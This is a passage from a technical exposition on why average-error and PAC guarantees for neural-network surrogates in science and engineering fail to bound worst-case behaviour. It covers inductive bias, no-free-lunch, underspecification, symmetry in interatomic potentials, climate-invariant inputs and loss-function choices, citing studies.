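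In the plots, the largest error was clearly above the L¹ and L² errors. For functions of one input, the largest error seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In one example with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024 and the largest was 0.0027, about 11 times as large. The student did not reproduce narrow spikes of the teacher that lay between the samples, much as in the proof.

These teachers were random, so the gap does not depend on an adversary choosing the target. But the gap was much smaller than in the worst case, and the experiments used at most three inputs.

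### When an average does limit the maximum

If the error cannot change too quickly, a high peak must have wide sides, and these raise the average. Suppose the inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the error reaches a maximum E, and its slope never exceeds L. On at least one side of the peak, the graph of the error then lies on or above a triangle of height E and base E/L, as long as the triangle fits in the interval. The triangle's area is E²/(2L), and the average error cannot be smaller than that. Therefore

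E ≤ √(2·L·average error).

With L = 50 and an average error of 0.0028, the maximum error is at most 0.53, a bound nearly 200 times the average.

With d inputs, a pyramid takes the place of the triangle, and the same argument gives

E ≤ ( (d + 1)·Lᵈ·average error )^(1/(d+1)),

where the error changes by at most L times the largest change in any one input. For L = 50:

| Inputs | Maximum guaranteed by an average of 0.0028 | Average needed to guarantee a maximum of 0.01 |
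|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 5 | 13 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 15 | 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

PAC sample sizes grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, so a function with just three inputs would already require tens of trillions of examples. This argument also weights every part of the domain equally, whereas a PAC guarantee covers the average over the training distribution, which may assign very little probability to the region with the peak.

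Engineers also need a value for L. The slope of the error is at most the slope of the target plus the slope of the network. Knowledge of the physics may provide a limit on the target's slope. A simple way to limit the network's slope is to multiply together the limits for each layer, but the result is very pessimistic, at about 4 trillion for the seven-layer example with weights of up to 2. Tools that verify a particular trained network over a region can find much smaller limits.

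### Targets that are easier to learn

The theorem is a worst-case result. Every learner fails on at least one target, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether failure is typical. Few physical quantities are zero everywhere except in one tiny box. Some do change abruptly, as when water in a pipe starts to boil, and an engineer who wants to rule out such changes needs a reason that does not come from the samples.

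Knowledge about the target can remove the difficulty entirely. If the target is known to be a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, its values at m distinct points determine it exactly. A nonzero polynomial of this kind cannot be zero at all m points, so the target cannot contain a bump that the samples miss. Berner and colleagues mention similar results for polynomials in many variables with few nonzero terms, and for some kernel classes, whose functions are combinations of copies of a fixed function centred at different points. An engineer could fit a polynomial and then write it as a neural network, but this would fix most of the network's weights in advance, which is not how deep learning is normally used.

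Adcock and Dexter compared polynomial approximation with trained ReLU networks in practice, measuring the relative L² error. Their polynomial method used compressed sensing, a technique for finding a few important terms among thousands of candidates. On a very smooth function of eight variables, it reached nearly eight correct digits, while the networks reached at most three. On a less smooth function, the best networks had about a fifth of the polynomial method's error. When the target jumped from 0 to 1 across a plane, the polynomial method failed to converge in two or more dimensions, and the networks reached at most two correct digits.

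Adcock and Dexter also proved that some combination of architecture and training procedure can match the polynomial method on very smooth functions. The resulting network imitates polynomials, so it does no better than the polynomial method and loses the flexibility that helped the ordinary networks on the rougher targets. Adcock and Dexter tested only fully connected ReLU networks with squared loss, and they expected some other designs to do better.

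### Smooth networks and finite precision

Berner and colleagues' proof needs a bump that is exactly zero outside its box, which ReLU makes possible. Many networks for scientific problems use the smooth S-shaped function tanh instead, and a tanh network cannot be exactly zero throughout a region without being zero everywhere. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) extends most of the result to tanh networks. A computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to zero, so a tanh bump only needs to fall below that threshold outside its box. With 15 inputs, 12 layers of 45 neurons, weights of up to 2 and a threshold of 10⁻⁶⁹, even 10⁷¹ samples cannot guarantee a uniform error below 0.49.

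In November, the same two mathematicians proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that exact outputs at almost any choice of 2P + 1 inputs determine the whole function computed by a tanh network with P weights. The 12-layer network has about 21,500 weights, so about 43,000 samples would be enough. If the samples contain small errors, the uniform error is at most a constant times the sum of the sampling error and the fitting error. This bound holds within any closed and bounded set of networks that excludes degenerate cases, such as networks with duplicate neurons.

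The two results are compatible because the constant can be enormous. The June paper shows that two of the 12-layer networks can differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ at every sample and still differ by about 0.5 elsewhere. For a set that contains such a pair, the constant must be above 10⁶⁸, and ordinary double-precision rounding errors would make the answer useless. Finding the right weights is a further problem, because the November paper guarantees that training converges to them only from a starting point that is already close enough. The theorem could still be useful for a restricted set of networks if somebody can show that its constant is moderate.

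### Surrogates whose inputs are functions

Many surrogates take an entire function as input, such as the temperature throughout a room, and predict another function, such as the temperature an hour later. Networks designed for this are called neural operators. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) studied how quickly they can learn in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. The gap in the title is between the number of weights that can represent a target well, which may be small, and the number of samples needed to learn those weights.

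Their proof also uses a hidden bump. For any N samples in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, there is at least an even chance that a randomly chosen point differs from each sample by more than ¼·N^(−1/d) in at least one coordinate. For a million samples, this distance is 0.00000025 with one input, 0.1 with 15 inputs and nearly 0.25 with 1,000. A function has infinitely many coordinates, so the argument applies for every d, and extra samples barely shrink the gaps.

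Grohs and colleagues proved that, for the classes they studied, no method can guarantee a rate faster than N^(−1/2) for the L² error. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. For the uniform error, no method can guarantee a rate of N^(−β) for any positive β. This rules out a guarantee even for β = 0.1, where halving the error would take 1,024 times as many samples. These limits apply even if very small networks can represent the targets accurately, and they cover widely used designs such as the Fourier neural operator.

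Grohs and colleagues expect that limiting the slope would leave the gap essentially unchanged, and earlier research had already ruled out such rates for general operators with limited slope. They point to better results for holomorphic operators, which are so smooth that their behaviour near one input determines their behaviour much further away. It is also an open question whether samples would help if they carried information about the whole target instead of its value at one input. For now, developers of a neural operator can expect a useful uniform bound only if they know their simulation has a special structure such as holomorphy.

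## Inductive bias: how the choice of model decides behaviour away from the data

Developers have to know about a property like holomorphy in advance, because no finite sample can establish it. Every learning method depends on some assumption of this kind, because many functions agree at the sampled inputs and differ elsewhere. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it select one of these functions over the others.

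### Where the preference comes from

Suppose two sensors measure the temperature of a tank, and a model has to estimate the true temperature from their readings x₁ and x₂. Both sensors work throughout the training data, so both readings always equal the true temperature. The model is a·x₁ + b·x₂, and every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. If the second sensor later fails and reads 0 while the tank is at 100 degrees, the estimate is 100a, which could be any number. Several parts of the design can settle it:

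- Hypothesis class: if the developers allow only multiples of x₁, then a = 1 and the estimate is 100.
- Architecture: a network that adds the two readings before doing anything else has to weight them equally, so the estimate is 50.
- Input features: if the developers supply only the larger of the two readings, the estimate is 100.
- Regularisation: a small extra penalty on a² + b² during training favours small weights and gives almost exactly a = b = ½, so the estimate is about 50.
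- Optimiser: gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, ends at a = b = ½ if it starts from zero. If it starts at a = 1, b = 0, it stays there, because the loss is already zero.

All of these models have zero average error on the training distribution, which never produces unequal readings. Any PAC bound on average error that holds for one of them therefore also holds for the others, and they all score the same on a held-out test.

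Real architectures impose stronger preferences. A graph neural network represents data as nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, and each node repeatedly combines its own state with a summary of its neighbours' states. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) traces the strengths and typical failures of these networks to two design choices, a summary that ignores the order of the neighbours and an update rule shared by every node.

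### The no-free-lunch theorem

The earlier argument that no sample size is enough for a class of infinite VC dimension was a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. The PAC form of the theorem covers any method that learns a yes-or-no function from m examples when there are at least 2m possible inputs. For every such method, there is a target function and an input distribution on which its expected error rate is at least 1/4, although some other method makes no errors there.

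Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone who knows whether six kinds are tasty has two left to predict, and those two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one case, wrong about both in another, and right about only one in the other two. Averaged over the four cases, every way of predicting is therefore wrong half the time.

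The proof extends this count:

1. Let D be uniform on 2m inputs, and consider all 2²ᵐ possible targets.
2. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. For each target, there is a twin that differs from it only at one given unseen input. The method receives the same data for both and makes the same prediction, which is wrong for exactly one of them.
3. Averaged over all targets, the error on unseen inputs is therefore ½. These inputs have at least half of the total probability, so the average error is at least ¼.
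4. At least one target must be as bad as the average. A method that ignores the data and always returns that target makes no errors on it.

Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, an expected error of ¼ also yields the earlier figures of 1/8 and 1/7.

### Whether the theorem undermines learning

David Wolpert, who published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He applied this even to cross-validation, which chooses the model that is most accurate on data kept out of training. In his view, this has no more formal justification than choosing the model that is least accurate on that data.

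The conclusion depends on giving every target equal weight. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that equal weights describe a universe in which the label of every unseen input is a coin toss, so learning is impossible by assumption. Wolpert replied that people who use a learning method have to show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because Wolpert has not justified the equal weights either. It is also unclear what it would mean for the universe to assign probabilities to targets. They accept only the weaker conclusion that no method that relies on data alone succeeds in every situation where some method could.

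Many standard learning methods need more than data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, also needs a hypothesis class, and its guarantee is relative to that class. With 1,000 functions in the class and 10,000 examples, its expected error is within 1.9 percentage points of the lowest in the class. A method that returns the function with the most mistakes on the sample has an expected error within the same margin of the highest. Learning theory can therefore justify preferring empirical risk minimisation to this method whatever the class, but it cannot justify the choice of class. Hume's problem still applies to that choice, which fits Sterkenburg's view that the guarantees are only relative.

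Wolpert's equivalence should not worry engineers much, since nobody believes that the pressure in a cooling pipe is random at every untested input. Justifying the choice of model class is a more serious problem, especially for deep networks, where Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that method and model are hard to separate. A large network can represent almost any function, so much of its bias comes from the architecture and the optimiser, and nobody has stated that bias as an assumption that can be examined.

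### Beyond the range of the data

Along any straight line away from the origin, a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must be linear far enough out. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range, where straight lines fitted to the predictions always had an R² above 0.99. For two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, they proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

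Suppose a network learns x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. At x = 10 it returns 19 instead of 100. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, whatever their depth, width and learning rate.

The models extrapolated linear targets well, but only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant or kept some inputs positive, the errors were much larger. A pump surrogate trained only on forward flow would not meet this condition, even if the true relationship were linear.

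Replacing ReLU with another activation function changes the bias without removing it. Networks built from tanh extrapolated tanh well but not other targets. Networks built from x² extrapolated quadratics with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce higher powers. Xu and colleagues had more success when they built the nonlinear step of a problem into the network. For example, the shortest distance to a place on a map can be found by adding each neighbour's shortest distance to the length of the road connecting it to that place, then taking the smallest sum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which it can extrapolate because addition is linear.

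Periodic targets need a periodic element. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proposes replacing ReLU with "Snake", the function x + sin²(x), with an adjustable frequency. If the frequency is right, a network of such units can continue a wave beyond the data, which programmer B's sine network could not. In experiments for *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), training often pushed the frequency of Snake networks as high as possible instead of finding the true one. When the frequency was trainable, the networks failed even to learn the Snake function itself. Even a 1 percent error in the frequency puts the prediction half a cycle out after 50 cycles, so peaks appear where there should be troughs.

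### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The designs above differ in ways a developer could see. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models can diverge even when developers make all the same deliberate choices. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

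"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the usual ImageNet test set, their average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test score did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated pictures. Much larger models, trained partly on another dataset of 300 million images, were more accurate but had the same problem. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, against 0.1 on the ordinary test.

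Small models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook epidemic model in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.1 per day. If the infectious period is 2 days, then β is 0.6 and about 1.5 percent of the population is infected at the peak. If it is 20 days, β is 0.15 and the peak is 30 percent. Both versions fit the early data identically, so training returns whichever one is closer to its starting point. Epidemiologists choose between them using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

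Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The most accurate model for that training distribution has to use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, one of the equally accurate models may behave properly, but nothing ensures that training produces it. A manufacturer who retrains an approved component with a new seed may get the same test score but different behaviour in conditions absent from the test set. D'Amour and colleagues saw this in ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease, whose accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

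They recommend stress-testing each behaviour that an application requires and using subject knowledge to constrain the model during training. Their results suggest that such constraints need not reduce ordinary test accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) explores this kind of training for prostate cancer, using clinicians' experience to correct the model.

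### Symmetry and conservation laws

Physics provides some of the most reliable constraints. Rotating an isolated molecule leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces on its atoms by the same angle. Swapping two identical atoms changes nothing. A network with such a symmetry built in is called equivariant, or invariant if its output does not change.

A symmetry shrinks the hypothesis class by excluding every function that violates it. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 binary inputs, and the earlier formula for finite classes gives a sample size of about 73 million at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. If the order of the inputs does not matter, the output can depend only on how many of them are 1. That leaves 2²¹ functions, and about 2,150 examples are enough. The symmetry also holds at every input, including those that the training distribution never produces, so it provides a small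 uniform guarantee inside a learned component.

A model can similarly be built to conserve energy. For N atoms, a network could learn 3N separate functions, one for each component of the force on each atom. If it instead learns a single function for the energy and computes the forces from its slope, moving the atoms around a closed path can neither create nor destroy energy.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured how much data such constraints save. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures. In each case, the error fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to a negative power:

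| Design | Exponent | Extra data to halve the error | Extra data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times | about 1,700 times |
| Equivariant, with simple vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times | about 370 times |
| Invariant, with distances and angles among four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Equivariant, with higher-order geometry | 0.75 | 2.5 times | about 22 times |

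Symmetry alone cannot explain these differences, since the last three designs all respect rotations and still range from 0.39 to 0.75. How richly a network represents directions and angles seems to matter at least as much. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, makes a related point about an earlier comparison whose baseline was already rotation-invariant. It also ranks the symmetries by importance. Models that depend on the order of identical atoms fail entirely, while rotational symmetry gives the largest reduction in the data needed.

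Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network about rotations by penalising its errors on five rotated copies of each example. Training then took six times as much computation, and the error fell no faster with additional computation than it had without the penalty. They caution that they tested only one such penalty, at an academic scale, and did not study the special pretraining that some unconstrained models use.

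### Learning the symmetry from data

Some developers have nonetheless dropped built-in symmetry, because equivariant operations are complicated and run slowly on standard hardware, and a large enough network might learn the symmetry by itself. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh count the protein model AlphaFold 3 and the interatomic potential Orb among the successes of this approach. They also cite Johann Brehmer and colleagues, who found that unconstrained networks can match equivariant ones when given rotated training examples and enough computation. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports that as the training set grew from one million to four million examples, a network that learned the symmetry came closer to obeying it, and its accuracy improved by 40 to 60 percent.

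Accuracy on a test set does not show that a learned symmetry is reliable. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 pretrained potentials with 14 checks whose correct answers are known exactly from physics. For instance, rotating a structure must not change its energy, and doubling a crystal must double its energy. All 64 models had small reported errors on held-out data, yet their overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. On the rotation check, potentials with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, while Orb and two other families that learn the symmetry from data scored close to zero.

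A small deviation can produce a score near zero. The score is e^(−d/λ) for a deviation d, and λ is 10⁻³ for symmetry, so a deviation of 0.01 scores below 0.0001. The check shows that the learned symmetry is inexact, but not that a simulation will fail. Numerical precision also affects the comparison, because the models that can run in double precision all come from two families, and the others have larger rounding errors. Hänseroth and Dreßler do not recommend excluding any type of model, and they note that direct force prediction is faster, which can make it the sensible choice for screening many materials.

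Other results suggest that building less physics into a model has real drawbacks. Two versions of Orb share most of their network, but one predicts forces directly and the other derives them from an energy. On a check of whether forces and energy agree, the first scored 0.21 and the second 0.82. Forces that do not come from an energy can make a long simulation steadily gain or lose energy. In another case, fine-tuning a potential reduced its errors against reference calculations, but its energy surface deteriorated until simulations with it broke down. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) compares models that also estimate their own uncertainty. After the inputs were randomly rotated, every method's uncertainty estimates tracked the actual errors slightly less well, and the drop was largest for the method without built-in symmetry.

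Developers can restore some missing symmetries after training. Some interatomic potentials, for example, respect rotations but not reflections. Averaging their predictions for a structure and its mirror image restores reflection symmetry exactly but doubles the computation. For a safety argument, exact symmetry is more useful than a small measured deviation from it.

### Climate-invariant inputs

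Developers can also put their knowledge into the inputs. The grid cells of a climate model are too large to show individual clouds, so the model needs a separate component to estimate how clouds heat and dry each column of air. Neural networks can learn this from finer simulations, but tend to fail in a warmer climate than the one they trained on. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, looked for inputs whose distributions hardly change as the climate warms, and replaced three of the usual ones:

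- Specific humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, became relative humidity, its ratio to the most the air can hold. That maximum rises by roughly 7 percent per degree, but the ratio stays mostly between 0 and 1.
- Temperature became the buoyancy of an imaginary plume of air rising from near the surface, which indicates how readily storm clouds form.
- The heat that evaporation carries up from the surface became a quantity that depends mainly on wind speed, after division by the dryness of the air near the surface.

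They trained networks on a simulated planet covered with water and tested them on the same planet with a surface 8 degrees warmer. The errors are mean squared errors in W²/m⁴:

| Model | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, usual inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Neural network, usual inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, new inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Neural network, usual inputs, trained in the warm climate | – | 362 |

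The two neural networks trained on the cold climate would score almost the same on a held-out test from that climate, but their errors differ by a factor of five in the warm climate. Linear regression fits the cold climate worse than either network, yet it beats the ordinary network in the warm climate because a straight line can go wrong in fewer ways. Beucler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which enforcing conservation laws almost exactly did not remove such errors, since a network can conserve energy perfectly and still put the heating at the wrong height.

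The new inputs did not help everywhere. The replacement for evaporation works less well over land, where evaporation depends on more than the dryness of the air. When the researchers trained on a planet with continents and tested on the water-covered one, the error was 312 with the new inputs, compared with 247 with the usual ones. They compared predictions only with stored simulation data and did not run the networks inside a climate model.

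Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, repeated the comparison with another network and a warming of 4 degrees. In the original climate, the usual inputs and the hand-designed ones (relative humidity and buoyancy) both gave an R² of 0.72. In the warmer climate, R² fell to 0.26 with the usual inputs and 0.46 with the hand-designed ones. They then trained a network to learn climate-invariant inputs, which raised R² to 0.53 in the warmer climate and 0.75 in the original one. They suggest that hand-designed inputs can discard useful information. However, their method requires inputs from the warmer climate during training, though not the correct outputs, and its results varied more between random seeds.

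### When the assumption is false

A wrong assumption in a model limits its accuracy in a way that more data cannot fix. For example, the energy of a polar molecule in a fixed electric field depends on the molecule's orientation. A network that assumes rotational symmetry, taking the molecule's structure as input but ignoring its orientation, must return the same energy for every orientation. If the molecules point in random directions, the best single answer has a root-mean-square error of 58 percent of the field's largest effect. An agnostic PAC guarantee would still hold with a tiny ε, because it compares the network only with the best one in its class, and every network in the class has this limitation.

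In that case the developers would at least notice that the network fits its training data badly. If every molecule in the training set pointed along the field, the fit would be excellent, and so would the result on a held-out test from the same source. But if a molecule later turned the opposite way, the network would give it an energy wrong by twice the field's largest effect.

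## The loss function: which errors training makes small

The loss function sets how much a wrong energy counts, and the developers choose it along with the hypothesis class. A PAC guarantee limits the expected value of one particular loss. Developers who prove a bound for squared error need a further argument to conclude anything about missed leaks or failed simulations.

### Stand-in losses

Training often minimises a different loss from the one that matters. The users of a leak detector care about its error rate, but gradient descent cannot reduce an error rate directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. Developers therefore use a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate loss (unrelated to surrogates for simulations). A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct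 answer. With two possible answers, the network makes a mistake only when p is at most ½, so each mistake adds at least one bit to the total loss. An average loss of 0.02 bits therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 2 percent.

A lower logarithmic loss does not always mean fewer mistakes. A detector that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.6 makes no mistakes, and its average loss is 0.74 bits. A second detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in 95 percent of cases and 0.1 in the rest. It is wrong 5 percent of the time, but its average loss is only 0.18 bits, so training would favour it.

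For many surrogates, no loss on single predictions captures what users want, such as aircraft that stay apart or a simulated crystal that melts at the right temperature. Galibert and colleagues list unsuitable training objectives as a common pitfall in industry. They note that mean squared error measures only a component's technical performance, and that 95 percent accuracy means little unless one knows how the other 5 percent of cases are distributed.

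### One dangerous case in 10,000

Suppose a surrogate predicts the pressure in a cooling pipe and is wrong by 0.5 bar in each of 10,000 test cases. A second surrogate has the same errors except in one case, a leak, where it is wrong by 10 bar.

| Measure | First surrogate | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (bar) | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Mean squared error (bar²) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Mean fourth power of the error (bar⁴) | 0.06 | 1.06 |
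| Largest error (bar) | 0.5 | 10 |

The leak raises the mean squared error by only 4 percent. If the second surrogate's other errors fell from 0.5 to 0.48 bar, its mean squared error would drop to 0.24, lower than the first surrogate's, even though it would still make the dangerous mistake.

The fourth power does reveal the problem, but estimating it takes far more data. If errors can reach 10 bar, the squared error ranges up to 100 and the fourth power up to 10,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fourth power needs 10,000 times as many samples as the squared error for the same ε.

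### Blurred weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, squared error can favour a forecast that is certain to be wrong, and this affects ordinary forecasts as well as rare ones. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 30 m/s in one of two neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one cell is perfect half the time. Otherwise it has a squared error of 900 in each cell, which meteorologists call the double penalty, so its expected total is 900. A forecast of 15 m/s in both cells has a total of only 450 in either case. The loss therefore favours the weak, spread-out storm, even though it will certainly not occur.

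Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Let the true value vary with a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the best forecast by this measure varies only 60 percent as much as the real weather. Its error is 0.64, compared with 0.8 for a forecast that varies realistically. Small features suffer most because they are the hardest to predict.

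To repair this, Subich and colleagues split the squared error into two parts, (σ − 1)² for the wrong amplitude and 2σ(1 − ρ) for the imperfect correlation. A weaker forecast reduces the second part, so they changed the loss to

(σ − 1)² + 2·max(σ², 1)·(1 − ρ).

The changed loss is smallest at σ = 1 for any ρ. For a whole weather map, the method first separates the map into waves of different lengths, then applies the changed loss to each length.

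They used this loss to fine-tune GraphCast, a neural weather model from Google DeepMind, which took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the real variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. The new version kept realistic variation down to about 160 km, where it began to add too much, so the two distances don't measure quite the same thing. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the original model predicted winds that were too weak, and the bias grew with forecast length. Fine-tuning removed this growing bias and left the errors in storm position unchanged.

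The repair addresses only one way a forecast can be unrealistic, and Subich and colleagues had not tested it in a different climate. The repair also shows that a single score can mislead. At the same correlation, a sharp forecast has a larger squared error than a blurred one, so a developer who selects models by squared error will keep the blurred one.

### Force errors and unstable simulations

Developers of interatomic potentials usually report the average force error on stored structures, but their users want to run long simulations. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested nine models in both ways. For liquid water, they ran five simulations with each model for up to 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and recorded how long the water's structure stayed within a plausible range. These are five of the models, with force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt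 per ångström:

| Model | Average force error | Average stable time (ps) | Error in spacing of oxygen atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 |

GemNet-T had the smallest force error of the nine models, but its simulations broke down after 25 picoseconds on average. SphereNet had the largest force error, and its simulations stayed stable throughout, although the simulated water had the wrong structure.

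A large force error on one atom barely changes the average. The simulated water had 192 atoms, so an error of 1,000 units on one of them adds only about 5 to the average for that structure and 0.005 to an average over a thousand structures. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) treats the average and maximum force errors as separate targets because a single badly mispredicted atom can crash a simulation. In the simulations that Fu and colleagues examined, collapse usually followed very soon after the first local errors. Training on more data did not make GemNet-T or DimeNet stable, and shorter time steps did not help GemNet-T. Force error was a better guide to simulation performance for a solid lithium conductor, where most models completed their runs and those with smaller force errors also tended to predict the movement of lithium more accurately.

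Three years later, *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) offered a partial explanation. A simulation keeps its total energy steady over a long run only if the predicted energy varies smoothly as the atoms move. This smoothness depends on higher derivatives of the energy, which a loss on energies and forces does not measure. For example, some models speed up training by counting only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the energy jumps whenever one atom replaces another on the list. In one comparison, this shortcut changed the average force error only from 44.0 to 44.1, but the simulations no longer conserved energy. Among models that conserved energy in simulations, test error was a better predictor of how well a model computed physical properties.

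*Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 general-purpose potentials with 17 quantum-mechanical simulations of different materials. On average, models with smaller force errors also reproduced the arrangement and vibration of the atoms better. Pressure errors, however, correlated poorly with every other measure, perhaps because the training data contained imprecise stress values. There were also exceptions for individual materials. On an alloy of platinum and cobalt, UMA-M-P1, one of the newest models, had a structural error of 21.5 percent, while the worst of the oldest group of models had 12.2 percent.

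*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer mismatch between force error and stability in simulations of a 149-atom cadmium selenide crystal. Of five models, Allegro had the smallest force errors, but its simulations remained unstable even after the researchers added 95 structures to its training data. NequIP ran for a full nanosecond without any extra data. SchNet had the largest force errors and also failed. The test covered only one crystal at one temperature, but a user who needs a particular material often has a similarly narrow case. Force error can help such a user choose which models to try, but the user has to run the simulation to find out whether it is stable.

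### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network is trained to approximate the solution of a differential equation without using known solutions as training data. Its loss is usually the mean squared residual, where the residual is how much the network's output violates the equation or its boundary conditions at a sampled point. If the residual is zero everywhere and the equation has only one solution, the network's output is that solution.

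A small residual can accompany a much larger error. The equation u′ = 10u with u(0) = 0 has the solution u = 0. A function that starts at zero and satisfies u′ = 10u + 0.001 has a residual of only 0.001 everywhere, but it reaches 2.2 at time 1. Still, the error up to that time is at most about 2,200 times the largest residual, so developers could make the error as small as they like by reducing the largest residual far enough.

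For some equations, even that is impossible with squared residuals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe the lowest possible cost of controlling a system from each of its states. They measured the residual with the Lᵖ norm, which raises it to the power p, integrates and takes the p-th root. The usual squared loss corresponds to p = 2, and larger values of p give more weight to large residuals. For a system with n state variables, they proved that:

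- for some equations of this type and every p from 1 to n/4, a function can meet the final condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small residual, yet be arbitrarily far from the solution;
- for a broad class of these equations, a small residual does guarantee a small error if p is large enough, and the required p grows in proportion to n.

The squared loss can therefore fail once n reaches 8. As p grows, the Lᵖ norm approaches the largest residual, so Wang and colleagues trained networks to reduce the largest residual instead. At every training step, they drew random points, moved them 20 times toward larger residuals, and then adjusted the weights to reduce the residual at the resulting points. The average relative error fell from 3.47 to 0.27 percent with 100 state variables and from 6.74 to 0.95 percent with 250.

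The method takes more computation, and its accuracy depends on its settings. Making the search steps four times as long raised the error from 0.27 to 8.8 percent. Training with p = 16 instead of using the search gave an error of 113 percent. The theorem also concerns the largest residual in the whole domain, which the search can miss.

Other failures occur on much simpler equations. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used the equation for a wave that moves at a constant speed β without changing shape. Networks learned the solution for slow waves, but at β = 30 their relative error was 90 percent. Training the same network on a slow wave first and gradually increasing the speed reduced the error to 2 percent, so the network was able to represent the solution. The researchers concluded that the physics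 term had made the loss so hard to minimise that training got stuck.

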